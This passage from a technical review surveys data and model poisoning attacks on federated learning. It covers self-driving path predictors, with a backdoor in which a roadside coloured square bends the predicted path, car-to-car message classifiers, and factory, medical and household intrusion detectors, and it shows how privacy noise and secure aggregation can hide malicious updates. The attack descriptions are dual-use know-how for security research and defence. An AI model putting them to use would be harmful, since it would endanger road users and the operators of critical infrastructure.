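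The study did not measure frequency, and its power-flow calculation could not show how frequency would change. Such a calculation describes a network that has already settled, whereas frequency changes in the seconds after supply and demand fall out of balance. This limitation matters especially for a microgrid that has just disconnected from the main grid, because it has few generators to steady its frequency.

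## Vehicles learning to predict their path

Self-driving software predicts the path a car should follow and passes it to the systems that steer and brake. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) trained a shared path predictor with 40 simulated vehicles, four of them malicious. One attack made the predictions so poor that any test would have exposed it. Another bent the predicted path to the right when a coloured square was in view, but left predictions almost unchanged otherwise.

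### What carmakers have tried so far

Carmakers usually send recordings from their vehicles to a data centre and train their models there. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning*, which describes a research project with Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact, gives two reasons for training in the vehicles instead: moving the recordings is slow and expensive, and laws increasingly restrict sending them abroad. *Federated learning for trajectory prediction*, Olander and Johansson's thesis project at Volvo Cars, adds that safety features could learn from unlikely situations on which carmakers cannot currently collect data.

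The most advanced system runs between data centres rather than cars. In October 2024, NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* described a federation with two participants. The recordings came from China and the United States, according to an NVIDIA event page (2024). The system had been in production for over a year and had produced a dozen models, including one that identifies the car's path and one that predicts how other objects will move. NVIDIA wanted a single model for several countries partly because a separate model for each would need its own regulatory approval. NVIDIA reports that most of the models did at least as well as ones trained in a single place.

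The two participants in this system take turns, each continuing training from the model the other has just returned, so their updates are never averaged. Robust aggregation rules cannot protect it because the coordinator never has a group of updates to compare. The coordinator would instead have to test each returned model on its own data. But both participants train models for the same company, so a malicious update would have to come from an insider or an intruder, not a rival.

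Toyota and the software company FEDML tested on-board training with radio-controlled cars on an indoor course. Each car carried a small computer that trained a model to predict how far the car could travel on its battery. *Distributed Battery Electric Vehicle (BEV) Range Estimation via Personalized Federated Learning* (2024), published by the industry consortium AECC, reports that central training used 275 megabytes of bandwidth and federated training about 21 megabytes across all the vehicles. The shared model's error was slightly higher than the centrally trained model's (0.0028 against 0.0025), but fell to between 0.0020 and 0.0023 when each of three cars trained its copy further on its own data. The bandwidth argument for federated learning is therefore stronger here than for water telemetry, although the test was tiny.

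Other projects were still preparing for use in vehicles in 2026. *Federated Fleet Learning*, a record from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, listed the project with Volvo Cars and Zenseact as ongoing in March 2026. Vinnova's *FREEPORT* describes a heavy-vehicle project, led by Volvo's truck engineers, that ended in August 2025. The partners installed data collection systems on test and customer vehicles, but the record does not mention a shared model trained on those vehicles. A follow-on project, described in Vinnova's *FREEWAY*, runs until August 2027. In *From Pilot to Production*, Solooki writes that most federated learning efforts in transport are still pilots and rarely reach production across a fleet. He works for a company that sells federated learning systems, but the Swedish and Japanese projects fit his description.

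### Predicting a path from one image

Garg and colleagues used the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of about 100,000 traffic scenes recorded in 14 European countries over two years. About 80,000 of the images were usable. From a single image, the model predicts 17 points along the car's future path, each with three coordinates. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because satellite positioning and motion sensors recorded where the car went.

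The researchers measured error by the test loss, which compares each true point $p_i$ with the predicted point $\hat{p}_i$:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{17}\sum_{i=1}^{17} \lVert p_i - \hat{p}_i \rVert_1$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the errors in the three coordinates, ignoring their signs. A point that is two units too far ahead and one unit too far to the left contributes 3. Garg and colleagues averaged the loss over the last ten rounds of training.

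Each vehicle had only 60 images at a time and received new ones each round, because a real car may lack the storage to keep old recordings. In each of the 30 rounds, the coordinator chose 10 of the 40 vehicles at random. Four of the 40 were malicious, so a round included one malicious vehicle on average. The probability of drawing none was 30%, and the probability of drawing three or four was about 4%.

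### Attacks that make every prediction worse

Garg and colleagues designed FLStealth, an untargeted attack in which a malicious vehicle first trains an honest model. The vehicle then trains a second model to predict as badly as possible while keeping its parameters close to the honest model's, and sends this second model to the coordinator. The table compares FLStealth with an existing attack that shuffles a model's parameters. The defences LFR, Loss Defence and LossFusion test updates on images the coordinator holds. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

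| Defence | Test loss, no attack | Test loss, shuffled parameters | Test loss, FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.11 | 4.40 | 342 billion |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.46 | 5.42 |
| MultiKrum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.18 | 3.3 million |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.13 | 484 |
| LFR | 3.06 | 3.07 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 4.44 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

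The losses can be this large because a predicted coordinate can be wrong by any distance. A poisoned path predictor can place a point millions of units from the road, whereas a poisoned digit classifier can at worst get every digit wrong. A few very large losses can also dominate an average. FLTrust's 484 could come from nine runs near 3 and one near 4,800, so the averages don't show how often each defence failed.

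The trimmed mean discarded two updates at each end, which is too few in a round where three or four of the ten vehicles are malicious. The chance of at least one such round in 30 is 72%. FLStealth also produces updates designed to resemble honest ones, so some may have escaped trimming in other rounds.

Krum and MultiKrum resisted the attacks better but had a higher loss when nobody attacked. The researchers set both rules to expect four malicious participants in ten, one more than the proof behind Krum allows.

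An ordinary test before release would catch a loss in the millions immediately. It should also catch a loss of 5.42, since the carmaker would know from earlier versions that a sound model has a loss of about 3. The attack could waste weeks of training or force the carmaker to abandon the federation, but a carmaker that tests its models would not install the corrupted one.

### Testing updates on the coordinator's own images

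With Loss Defence, the coordinator runs every model it receives on its own images, discards the four with the highest loss and averages the other six. This works against FLStealth because the attack raises the loss that the coordinator measures. It failed against shuffled parameters, where the loss of 4.44 was no better than with plain averaging. A shuffled model still predicts well by itself, so it passes the test, but averaging it with the others damages the shared model. The cause is probably the one McMahan and colleagues found with digit recognition, where averaging two working networks with differently arranged parameters produced a poor model.

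Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) tests the average instead. The coordinator checks how the loss changes when it leaves out each update in turn, then removes the updates whose removal lowers the loss most. Two attackers can defeat this if their updates partly cancel out. For example, if eight honest vehicles send 1.0 and two malicious ones send 11 and −9, the average is still 1.0. Leaving out the 11 moves it to −0.11 and leaving out the −9 moves it to 2.11, so removing either one appears to make the model worse. Garg and colleagues found that LFR then removed the updates from four honest vehicles, which increased the attackers' share of the average from two in ten to two in six.

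LossFusion runs both defences and keeps whichever resulting model has the lower loss on the coordinator's images. It kept the loss below 3.1 against every untargeted attack in the study, although none of those attacks was designed to defeat it.

A carmaker can supply test images more easily than a group of utilities can supply telemetry, because it has its own development vehicles. But the coordinator's images in this experiment came from the same collection as the vehicles'. If a carmaker's test images contained no snow, an honest car in northern Sweden might have one of the highest losses and be excluded from the average. These defences also removed four vehicles in every round, including the roughly 30% of rounds with no malicious vehicle.

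### A square that bends the path

Garg and colleagues called their backdoor the Off-Track Attack. The malicious vehicles added a small coloured square to some of their training images and changed the correct path in those images so that its last five points curved to the right. The researchers also tried to make the car go straight or zigzag, but only the right turn worked.

They then measured the loss on ordinary test images and on the same images with a square added. In both cases they compared the predictions with the path the car actually took, so a backdoor should raise only the second loss. The results are averages over five runs.

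| Defence | Loss on ordinary images | Loss with the square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| MultiKrum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |

On ordinary images, the poisoned models did about as well as models trained without an attack. With plain averaging, the loss was 3.19 with the attack and 3.11 without it. With FLTrust, the loss was slightly lower with the attack than without it. Every model in the table would therefore have passed a release test on ordinary images.

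Loss Defence and LossFusion reduced the effect of the square by about 40% but did not remove it. MultiKrum seems to have done best, but the paths its models predicted still turned when the square was in view. The researchers concluded that none of the defences stopped the attack. Tests on the coordinator's images fail because those images contain no squares. Comparing updates also fails, since most of a malicious vehicle's images are unaltered and its update therefore looks much like the rest.

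The differences look small partly because the loss averages over all 17 points and the attack changed only five. If those five account for the whole difference of 0.33, each is off by about 1.1 units more than before. But some of the difference may come from the squares hiding part of the road, which could affect an unpoisoned model too. The researchers did not report an unpoisoned model's loss on images with squares.

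The researchers also tried the backdoor on a photograph of a road in Singapore, in which a person holds up a computer screen showing the square. A model trained with LossFusion predicted a path to the right, away from the correct direction. When they edited the person out, the prediction was reasonable. This suggests that an attacker at the roadside could trigger the backdoor without access to the car. But the test used a single pair of images, and the edit removed the person along with the square, so a picture of the same person with a blank screen would have been a better comparison.

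### Still images instead of a moving car

Garg and colleagues divided the images among the vehicles at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A real car records long runs of similar images on the same roads and in the same weather, so its data differ systematically from those of other cars. The random split probably helped the defences that compare updates, because honest vehicles had much the same mix of scenes.

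The experiment also ended with the predicted path, which no real or simulated car followed. On a road, software makes a new prediction many times a second, and every movement of the car changes what the camera sees next. The square might leave the picture before the car had turned noticeably, or a small turn might keep it in view and make the error grow. Other parts of the car, such as radar or automatic braking, might also overrule a path that leads off the road. A driving simulator could test these possibilities and include the driver's reaction.

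### Cars that share models without a server

Later studies turned from path prediction to classification. In *Safeguarding Federated Learning-Based Road Condition Classification*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) consider shared models that classify road conditions from camera images. An attacker can target these models with false labels. Other researchers have removed the coordinator because moving cars cannot always reach one.

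*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) studies cars that exchange models directly with each other. Connected cars regularly broadcast their position, speed and acceleration so that other cars can avoid them. The shared model classifies these messages as harmless or malicious, in this case to detect an attacker who floods the network with messages. Each car trains on the messages it has received, sends its model to the cars in radio range and averages the models they send back with its own.

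An average of this kind can spread corrupted values to cars that never communicate with the attacker. Suppose four cars drive in a line and each can reach only the cars directly ahead and behind. The first is malicious and always sends −19. The other three start at 1.0 and, for simplicity, do no training between exchanges. After one exchange, the second car is at −5.67, while the third and fourth are still at 1.0. After two, the third car is at −1.22, and after three, the fourth is at −0.11. In practice, the honest cars would train between exchanges, which would pull their values back towards 1.0.

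Demir and colleagues simulated 100 cars, 94 of which had data. They reversed all the training labels of the cars that had been most accurate when training alone.

| Cars with reversed labels | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the worst car |
|---|---|---|
| None, each car training alone | 68.1% | 47.2% |
| None, cars sharing models | 80.0% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 73.8% | 64.8% |
| 47 | 66.2% | 41.9% |
| 70 | 53.1% | 31.5% |

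Sharing was still worthwhile with 25 poisoned cars, but with 47, half of those with data, the average car would have done better alone. The researchers observed that the poisoning spread over several hops, passed on from car to car, but the accuracy figures are averages for the whole network and do not show how quickly the damage fades with distance. With 47 poisoned cars, radio jamming that cut 25 of the best performers off from incoming models lowered average accuracy further, to 48.4%. In other combinations, jamming made little difference or helped slightly, because it also stopped bad models from spreading.

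Defences are harder to apply without a coordinator. No one sees all the updates, and if a car has three neighbours, two of them may be malicious even when attackers are rare in the network as a whole. Each car would need its own trustworthy test data to use a defence like LossFusion.

Most of the same researchers later tested a backdoor on this traffic data in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025). They trained the classifier to accept malicious messages that reported a chosen position. When one car trained alone, poisoning a tenth of its data let 94% of these messages through. When the cars shared models, poisoning ten cars let just over 20% through on average, and it took 70 poisoned cars to reach 90%. The researchers conclude that sharing models makes the network more resilient.

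That comparison is too favourable to sharing. The 94% applies only to the poisoned car, while the 20% is an average over the network. Before poisoning, the single car let through 1.5% of these messages. If ten cars trained alone on poisoned data and let through 94%, while the other 84 stayed at 1.5%, the average would be about 11%. Sharing therefore seems to have protected the poisoned cars at the expense of the rest. This estimate is rough because the single car was the most accurate in the network, and ordinary cars might let through more.

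### Poisoned data with correct labels

An engineer who inspected the training data in these experiments could find malicious messages labeled "harmless". *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that mislabels no messages. The attacker takes harmless messages, keeps their correct label and changes some of their values to extremes typical of malicious messages. The classifier learns that such extremes are harmless and then accepts malicious messages that contain them. As the number of poisoned cars grew, the attack succeeded more often, while accuracy on unaltered messages stayed nearly constant.

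In the proposed defence, software on each car looks for messages labelled harmless that resemble malicious ones. It relabels the most suspicious and discards some of the others. This kept the attack's success low without reducing ordinary accuracy. One of the defence's five warning signs is a large number of nearly identical messages, which this attack produces by writing the same values into each one. An attacker who varied the values would avoid that sign, though perhaps not the other four.

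Sagduyu and colleagues also ask when it pays to run the defence. Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the defence and $r_D$ its success rate with it, and let $c_A$ and $c_D$ be the costs of attacking and defending. If attacking is worthwhile only against an undefended network, and the defence costs less than the harm it prevents, neither side gains by always doing the same thing. The attacker attacks, and the defender defends, with the probabilities

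$$p_{\text{attack}} = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D}, \qquad p_{\text{defend}} = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D}$$

If an attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it, and the attack cost is 0.5 and the defence cost 0.06, the attacker attacks 10% of the time and the defender runs the defence half the time. Halving the defence cost would halve the frequency of attacks. These costs are on the same scale as the success rate, so a missed attack counts as at most 1, and a carmaker would find it hard to put a collision on that scale.

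The defence works on a car's own data before training begins. It can help an uncompromised car that has received falsified messages, but an attacker who controls the car's training software can switch the defence off. The physics check for water plants had a similar weakness.

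## Attack detectors on factory and medical gateways

A gateway connects machines, sensors or medical devices to the wider network. All their traffic passes through it, so it is a natural place for an attack detector. Researchers have proposed training such detectors by federated learning, but the resulting detectors can fail badly even when every participant is honest. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained one detector centrally and another by federated averaging, using the same recordings from industrial and medical devices. The central detector caught 99.3% of anomalous traces, while the federated one caught 53.0%.

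### Half the anomalies missed without an attacker

A trace summarises a stretch of a device's activity, such as a few hundred network events. Ten simulated participants held the traces. Eight had data from industrial and other connected devices, and two had medical device logs and patient alerts. The detector gives each trace a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the score is above 0.5.

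| | Central | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous traces caught | 15,319 of 15,420 | 8,174 of 15,420 |
| False alarms on normal traces | 484 of 7,278 | 14 of 7,278 |
| Recall, industrial devices | 0.992 | 0.917 |
| Recall, medical devices | 0.995 | 0.290 |

Nobody has a complete list of the anomalies in a real network, so an operator who saw false alarms fall from 484 to 14 might have concluded that the federated detector was better.

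The 53.0% recall also depends on when training stopped. Recall was above 99% in each of the first four rounds, 37.3% in round 19 and 53.0% in round 20, the last. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues attribute these swings to differences between the participants. About 95% of the medical traces were anomalous, against 47% of the industrial ones, so local training pulled the shared model in conflicting directions.

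Such a high share of anomalies also makes the central detector look better than it was. A detector that flagged every medical trace would have an F1 of 0.975, the same as the central detector's F1 on medical devices. The central detector's published error rates imply that it raised false alarms on nearly nine in ten normal medical traces. The federated detector had the same F1 in its first four rounds, when it flagged almost every medical trace, but by round 19 it caught only 0.3% of medical anomalies.

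According to the paper, the detector's inputs include the proportion of anomalous events in a trace, which would not be available to a detector in real use. Some of the trace counts are also inconsistent with one another. The experiment is good evidence that averaging can disrupt a detector's alarm threshold, but its exact figures may not hold in a hospital or factory.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

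Both detectors had an AUC of 0.995. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous trace scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so it measures how well a detector ranks traces and does not depend on the alarm threshold. A detector can rank traces perfectly and still miss half the attacks if its threshold is too high.

| Trace | Central score | Federated score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
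| Attack 2 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Attack 3 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Attack 4 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Normal 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Normal 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both detectors score every attack above every normal trace, so both have an AUC of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the central detector catches all four attacks and the federated one catches two. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the other two without a false alarm.

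The federated scores in the example are badly calibrated. With a well-calibrated detector, about 70% of the traces that score 0.7 are anomalous. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues measured the average gap between the scores and the actual share of anomalies. The gap was 0.008 for the central detector, 0.312 for the federated detector and 0.657 for the federated detector on medical devices.

They then corrected the scores by Platt scaling, which passes the detector's output $s$ through a curve fitted to labelled examples:

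$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

Fitting sets $a$ and $b$ so that the new score $p$ matches the observed share of anomalies. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the traces stays the same. With the threshold still at 0.5, recall on industrial devices rose from 0.917 to 0.995, but about 4% of normal traces triggered false alarms. A gateway that handled 1,000 normal traces a day would raise about 40 false alarms, which may be too many for a small security team.

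Recalibration raised recall on medical devices from 0.290 to 0.990, but the published figures imply that the detector then flagged about 78% of normal traces as attacks. It also ranked attacks above normal traces less reliably on these devices, with an AUC of 0.940, which the overall AUC of 0.995 obscures.

### One mislabelled participant on small hardware

Most experiments in this field simulate all the participants on one machine. Huang, Otal and Canbaz (2024), in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*, instead used the kind of small computers a gateway might contain, with a Raspberry Pi 4 as the coordinator and three to five Nvidia Jetson Nano boards as the participants. They trained a small neural network by plain averaging to sort recorded traffic into 11 classes, including normal traffic and several attacks. The traffic used DNP3, a protocol common in industrial control systems.

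One participant had wrong labels on 70% of its samples from six of the 11 classes. That participant made up a third of the smallest federation and a fifth of the largest. The shared model's accuracy ended only slightly below the roughly 70% it reached on clean data, and the damage shrank as more honest participants joined.

This result offers limited reassurance because the wrong labels were random and their effects partly cancelled out, whereas an attacker would mislabel attacks as normal every time. The detector was also already wrong three times in ten, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The tests on the boards showed that small computers can run the training, but a bad update moves an average just as far on a Jetson as in a simulation. The experiment had no real or simulated machinery behind the traffic.

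*BRFID* (2026) describes a more purposeful attack, in which one of three participants labels attack traffic as harmless. The shared detector combines 300 decision trees, 100 from each participant. If the trees decide by simple majority and the malicious ones always vote "harmless", an alarm needs votes from 151 of the 200 honest trees, which is about three quarters of them, compared with just over half without the attack.

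Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel's *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025) found that flipped labels had effects ranging from severe to slight, depending on the training settings and the data. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025), which also used network data, found that the coordinator easily detected flipped labels, but that altering the recorded traffic features did harm while accuracy stayed high.

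### Household devices that mislead an honest gateway

An attacker may be able to corrupt a shared detector without controlling a gateway. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, studied a detector for household devices such as cameras and smart plugs. Each home's gateway trains a model of normal traffic for each type of device, and the coordinator averages the models from many homes. In the attack, infected devices mix malware traffic with their ordinary traffic. The uncompromised gateway trains on the mixture, and the shared detector gradually learns to treat the malware as normal.

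The malicious traffic must be sparse enough to get past the current detector, which would otherwise exclude it from training. This limit was high, averaging 37% of the volume of normal traffic across five types of device.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 gateways using recordings from a weather station and from devices infected with the Mirai malware. The shared detector accepted all the malware traffic when 20 of the gateways had infected devices behind them and malicious traffic equalled 35% of normal traffic. It still recognised all normal traffic, so there were no extra false alarms to reveal the attack. The attack was not this effective when 5% or fewer of the gateways had an infected device.

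Two defences on the coordinator's side also failed. One sorted the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller group, but this worked only if the infected devices sent a lot of malicious traffic. The other capped the updates and added random noise, but it left the backdoor in place and, at the highest noise level, caused false alarms on nearly 6% of normal traffic.

Malware that spreads by itself through a flaw in one popular device could more plausibly compromise a fifth of all gateways than an intruder who breaks into sites one at a time. Factories that buy the same sensor could have that flaw behind every gateway.

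### What robust rules cost honest gateways

*FLAME* (2021) tested a backdoor on household device traffic with a stronger attacker, who controls the gateways' training and can alter their updates. The table shows how several rules performed.

| Rule | Malware traffic accepted | Normal traffic recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 100% | 84.0% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 99.2% |
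| Clipping with noise | 14.8% | 82.3% |
| Median | 0% | 87.7% |
| FLAME | 0% | 99.8% |

Median aggregation removed the backdoor, but the detector then flagged about one in eight normal samples as attacks. Krum was worse than no defence, because the backdoor survived and false alarms rose.

FLAME, the method the paper proposes, compares the directions of the updates and keeps the largest dense group, which must include more than half of the participants. It then caps the length of each remaining update at the median length and adds a little noise to the result. The paper also tests FLAME on 200 gateways, 80 of them malicious, with an attacker who varies the amount of poison between gateways so that no clear gap separates malicious updates from honest ones. By the paper's figures, the grouping step kept all 80 malicious updates and discarded about 80 of the 120 honest ones. Most of the updates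 in the average were therefore malicious, but capping and noise still removed the backdoor.

### An unusual site or a malicious one

Suppose a contractor logs in to one factory every night and sends its machines commands that no other factory receives. The factory's gateway learns to treat these commands as normal, and its update makes the shared detector less likely to flag them. An attacker who planned to send the same commands to other factories could submit the same update. The coordinator cannot distinguish the honest update from the malicious one using the updates alone, and this difficulty underlies the lower bound for heterogeneous data.

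If the coordinator excludes the honest factory, the shared detector will raise a false alarm there every night, and staff will learn to ignore the alarms. If it accepts the attacker's update, the other factories may get no alarm when the commands arrive.

*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) notes that a participant who mislabels one class in ten still sends mostly useful updates, and so resembles an honest participant with little or poor data. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), MultiKrum wrongly flagged about 26% of honest participants in a difficult test on traffic-sign images. A gateway federation with a similar error rate would regularly exclude honest sites simply because they differ from the others.

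Sudden changes in performance are not a reliable sign of an attack. In the study by Robalino-Díaz and colleagues, recall on medical devices fell from 78.7% to 0.3% in a single round, with no attacker present. Ezulike, Makura and colleagues, in *Cyber-Security in Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructure*, propose a "self-healing" detector that returns to an earlier model, isolates suspect participants and adjusts alarm thresholds when something looks wrong. They report good detection on industrial data but no test with a malicious participant. If performance dropped without an attack, as it did on the medical devices, such a system might isolate an honest hospital.

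An operator with labelled test traffic can investigate why a detector missed attacks by lowering its alert threshold. If it then catches them with few extra false alarms, the likely cause is poor calibration. If one kind of attack scores as low as normal traffic, no threshold will separate the two, and some participant has probably trained the detector to treat that attack as normal, though the test can't show whether this was deliberate.

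As with the power-quality classifier, the test has to score each kind of attack separately, because failure on a rare kind would barely lower the overall AUC. If the detector ranked 2% of the attack traces at random, an AUC of 0.995 would drop only to about 0.985.

### Local thresholds and site-specific models

The simplest remedy for poor calibration is for each site to set its own threshold. A site can run the shared detector on its own clean traffic and choose a threshold that only 0.5% of the scores exceed, as the water-plant researchers did. Unlike Platt scaling, this needs no labelled attacks. In the example above, the site would choose a threshold a little above 0.25 and catch all four attacks. A site whose normal traffic scored up to 0.45 would need a higher threshold.

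Local thresholds do little against a backdoor, because the attacker's chosen attack scores as low as normal traffic at every site. They may even give the attacker another way to avoid detection. If a poisoned model gave normal traffic higher scores at some sites, those sites would raise their thresholds to avoid false alarms and miss more attacks. An intruder already inside a site could also contaminate the clean traffic that the site uses to set its threshold.

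Another remedy is to train separate shared models for groups of similar sites or devices. The household detector does this by device type, so an attacker who infects weather stations does not affect the detector for cameras. But smaller groups are easier to corrupt. If only 1,000 of 10,000 gateways have a weather station, an attacker who needs a fifth of the participants has to compromise 200 gateways instead of 2,000. A separate federation for the medical devices would have had just two participants, so a single malicious one would have supplied about half of the average.

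Other designs combine a shared part with a private one. *Efficient Personalized Federated PCA with Manifold Optimization for IoT Anomaly Detection* (Xiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in which each site learns local patterns alongside the common ones. *Fed-DTCN* gives each participant a private encoder for its own peculiarities and a shared encoder for normal behaviour common to all sites. Its F1 stayed near 96% when the mix of traffic differed sharply between participants. That figure measures how well the design handles differences between honest participants, not how well it resists poisoning.

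A malicious participant can still corrupt the shared part of the model, as with the microgrids' shared encoder, and each site's private part may adapt to the corrupted signals it receives. Further training on a site's own normal traffic may not remove a backdoor, because that traffic contains no examples of the hidden attack.

A fully separate local detector gives stronger protection. Suppose the shared detector catches 90% of a certain kind of attack, the local one catches 50%, and their mistakes are independent. If either can raise the alarm, together they catch 95%. If an attacker makes the shared detector miss every attack of this kind, the local one still catches 50%. However, using both produces more false alarms, on up to 1% of normal traffic if each detector raises them on 0.5%, and the site has to collect enough clean data to train a useful detector by itself.

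## Privacy protections that hide a malicious update

Most of the defences described so far need a coordinator that can examine each participant's update. Many federations don't allow this, because an update can reveal the data behind it. Research on household forecasts showed that an attacker can reconstruct a home's electricity use from its gradient, and a plant's updates might similarly reveal how the plant runs. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, prevents this by showing the coordinator only the sum of the updates, while differential privacy adds random noise to them. Both methods also make it harder for the coordinator to detect a malicious update.

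### How 6, 0 and 3 hide 2, 3 and 4

Suppose participants A, B and C have the updates 2, 3 and 4. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, or mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 5, A and C on −1, and B and C on 2.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +5 and −1 | 6 |
| B | 3 | −5 and +2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | +1 and −2 | 3 |

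The coordinator receives 6, 0 and 3. They add up to 9, the same as 2 + 3 + 4, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use very large random masks, and totals wrap round at a fixed limit like the hours on a clock, so the coordinator learns nothing about an update from its masked value.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel. The values from A and B add up to 6, although their updates add up to 5. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter et al., 2021) describes how the coordinator can then reconstruct those masks. Here they added −1 and 2, so the coordinator subtracts 1 from 6 to get 5.

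The basic protocol keeps updates private but does not guarantee a correct sum. If B kept its update the same but subtracted 105 instead of 5, it would send −100, and the total would be −91 instead of 9.

### Which robust rules need more than a sum

The coordinator can still calculate a plain average, but most of the robust rules need information that the masks hide.

| Rule | What the coordinator needs | Possible from the sum alone? |
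|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The sum and the number of participants | Yes |
| Median, trimmed mean | Every participant's value for each parameter | No |
| Krum, MultiKrum | The distances between updates | No |
| FoolsGold, FLTrust | The direction of each update | No |
| Loss Defence, LFR | The effect of each update on test error | No |
| Norm clipping | The length of each update | Only if participants clip their own |
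| Majority of signs | The sum of the signs | Yes, if everyone sends only +1 or −1 |

In the running example, with nine honest values averaging 1.0 and one of −19, the coordinator learns only that the ten values add up to −10. It can test the new model, see that it is bad and discard the round, but it cannot tell which participant to exclude. A malicious utility could therefore block training for as long as it stayed in the federation. If it planted a backdoor instead, the test would probably not detect it.

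Participants could compute a median or run Krum on encrypted updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the general-purpose cryptography for this too resource-intensive to be practical. A less demanding compromise is to mask updates only within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages, as in bucketing. Ten utilities in five pairs would give the coordinator five averages to compare, but each utility's privacy would be limited because its update would be combined with only one other.

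### Noise as cover for an attacker

Differential privacy puts a number on how much an observer can learn. In its local form, each participant adds noise before sending its update. Let $M(x)$ be the noisy version of update $x$. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two possible updates $x$ and $x'$ and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

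With $\varepsilon = 0.7$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2, so apart from the small allowance $\delta$, no result can be more than about twice as likely under one update as under another. Seeing the result therefore reveals little about which update produced it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise.

Participants usually cap the length of their updates at some value $C$ and then add noise from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Analysis of the Differentially-Private Federated Learning in Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures*, give the standard deviation it needs as

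$$\sigma \ge \frac{cC}{\varepsilon}, \qquad c^2 > 2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the noise added to every parameter is about 5.4 times the cap. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of participants, which reduces it to about a tenth of the cap with 3,000 meters but only to 1.7 times the cap with ten utilities. Since the cap applies to the length of the whole update, noise this large in every parameter would swamp what ten utilities had learned. Local noise this strong is therefore practical only in large fleets.

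Noise also makes it harder for a coordinator to recognise bad updates. Suppose honest updates are close to 1.0 and the coordinator accepts anything between 0.8 and 1.2. If participants then add noise of up to 0.5 in either direction, the coordinator has to accept anything from 0.3 to 1.7 to avoid rejecting honest updates. If three of ten participants are attackers who send the lowest accepted value, the average is now about 0.79 instead of 0.94. Averaging tends to cancel honest noise, which is as often positive as negative, but not the attackers' changes, which all go in the same direction.

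Hossain and colleagues built an attack that uses this principle. The malicious participants add noise with the same spread as honest noise but a different average, and they watch the shared model's error to judge how large a shift they can risk. The researchers tested the attack on a simulated network of smart meters and reported that it lowered the accuracy of three anomaly detectors by 6.8%, 12.6% and 13.8%. These detectors examine updates rather than readings from a physical process.

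*Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, a 2025 follow-up by Hossain, Badsha and colleagues, explains these figures more clearly. The figures are in percentage points and compare the attack with a cruder one in which malicious participants send random numbers.

| What the detector checks | Malicious share | Accuracy against random updates | Accuracy against hidden updates |
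|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the other updates | 30% | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Error on test data | 10% | 86.8% | 74.2% |
| Both | 10% | 94.6% | 80.8% |

The table therefore does not show what a single malicious participant could do, and it includes some of the attack's better results. In the 2022 study, when 10% of participants were malicious, the accuracy of the distance check fell only from 90.3% to 89.1%. When 30% were malicious and the threshold was looser, the detector caught the new attack more easily than the random one, because the attackers started with too much noise.

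The detectors look weak. If accuracy means the share of updates judged correctly, and a tenth of participants are malicious, a detector that accepted every update would score 90%. A detector that scores 74.2% must wrongly exclude at least a sixth of the honest participants. The detectors also evaluated each round separately. A coordinator that knew which of its ten utilities sent each update could average each utility's updates over many rounds. This would reduce the noise and expose a constant shift, although an honest plant with unusual equipment might show one too.

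The data were also unusually uniform. The roughly 2.08 million readings, taken once a minute over 47 months, are the number a single home would produce, so the honest "meters" shared one household's habits. The attack raised the model's error, but the study did not simulate how the larger error would affect a grid.

### Choosing how much noise to add

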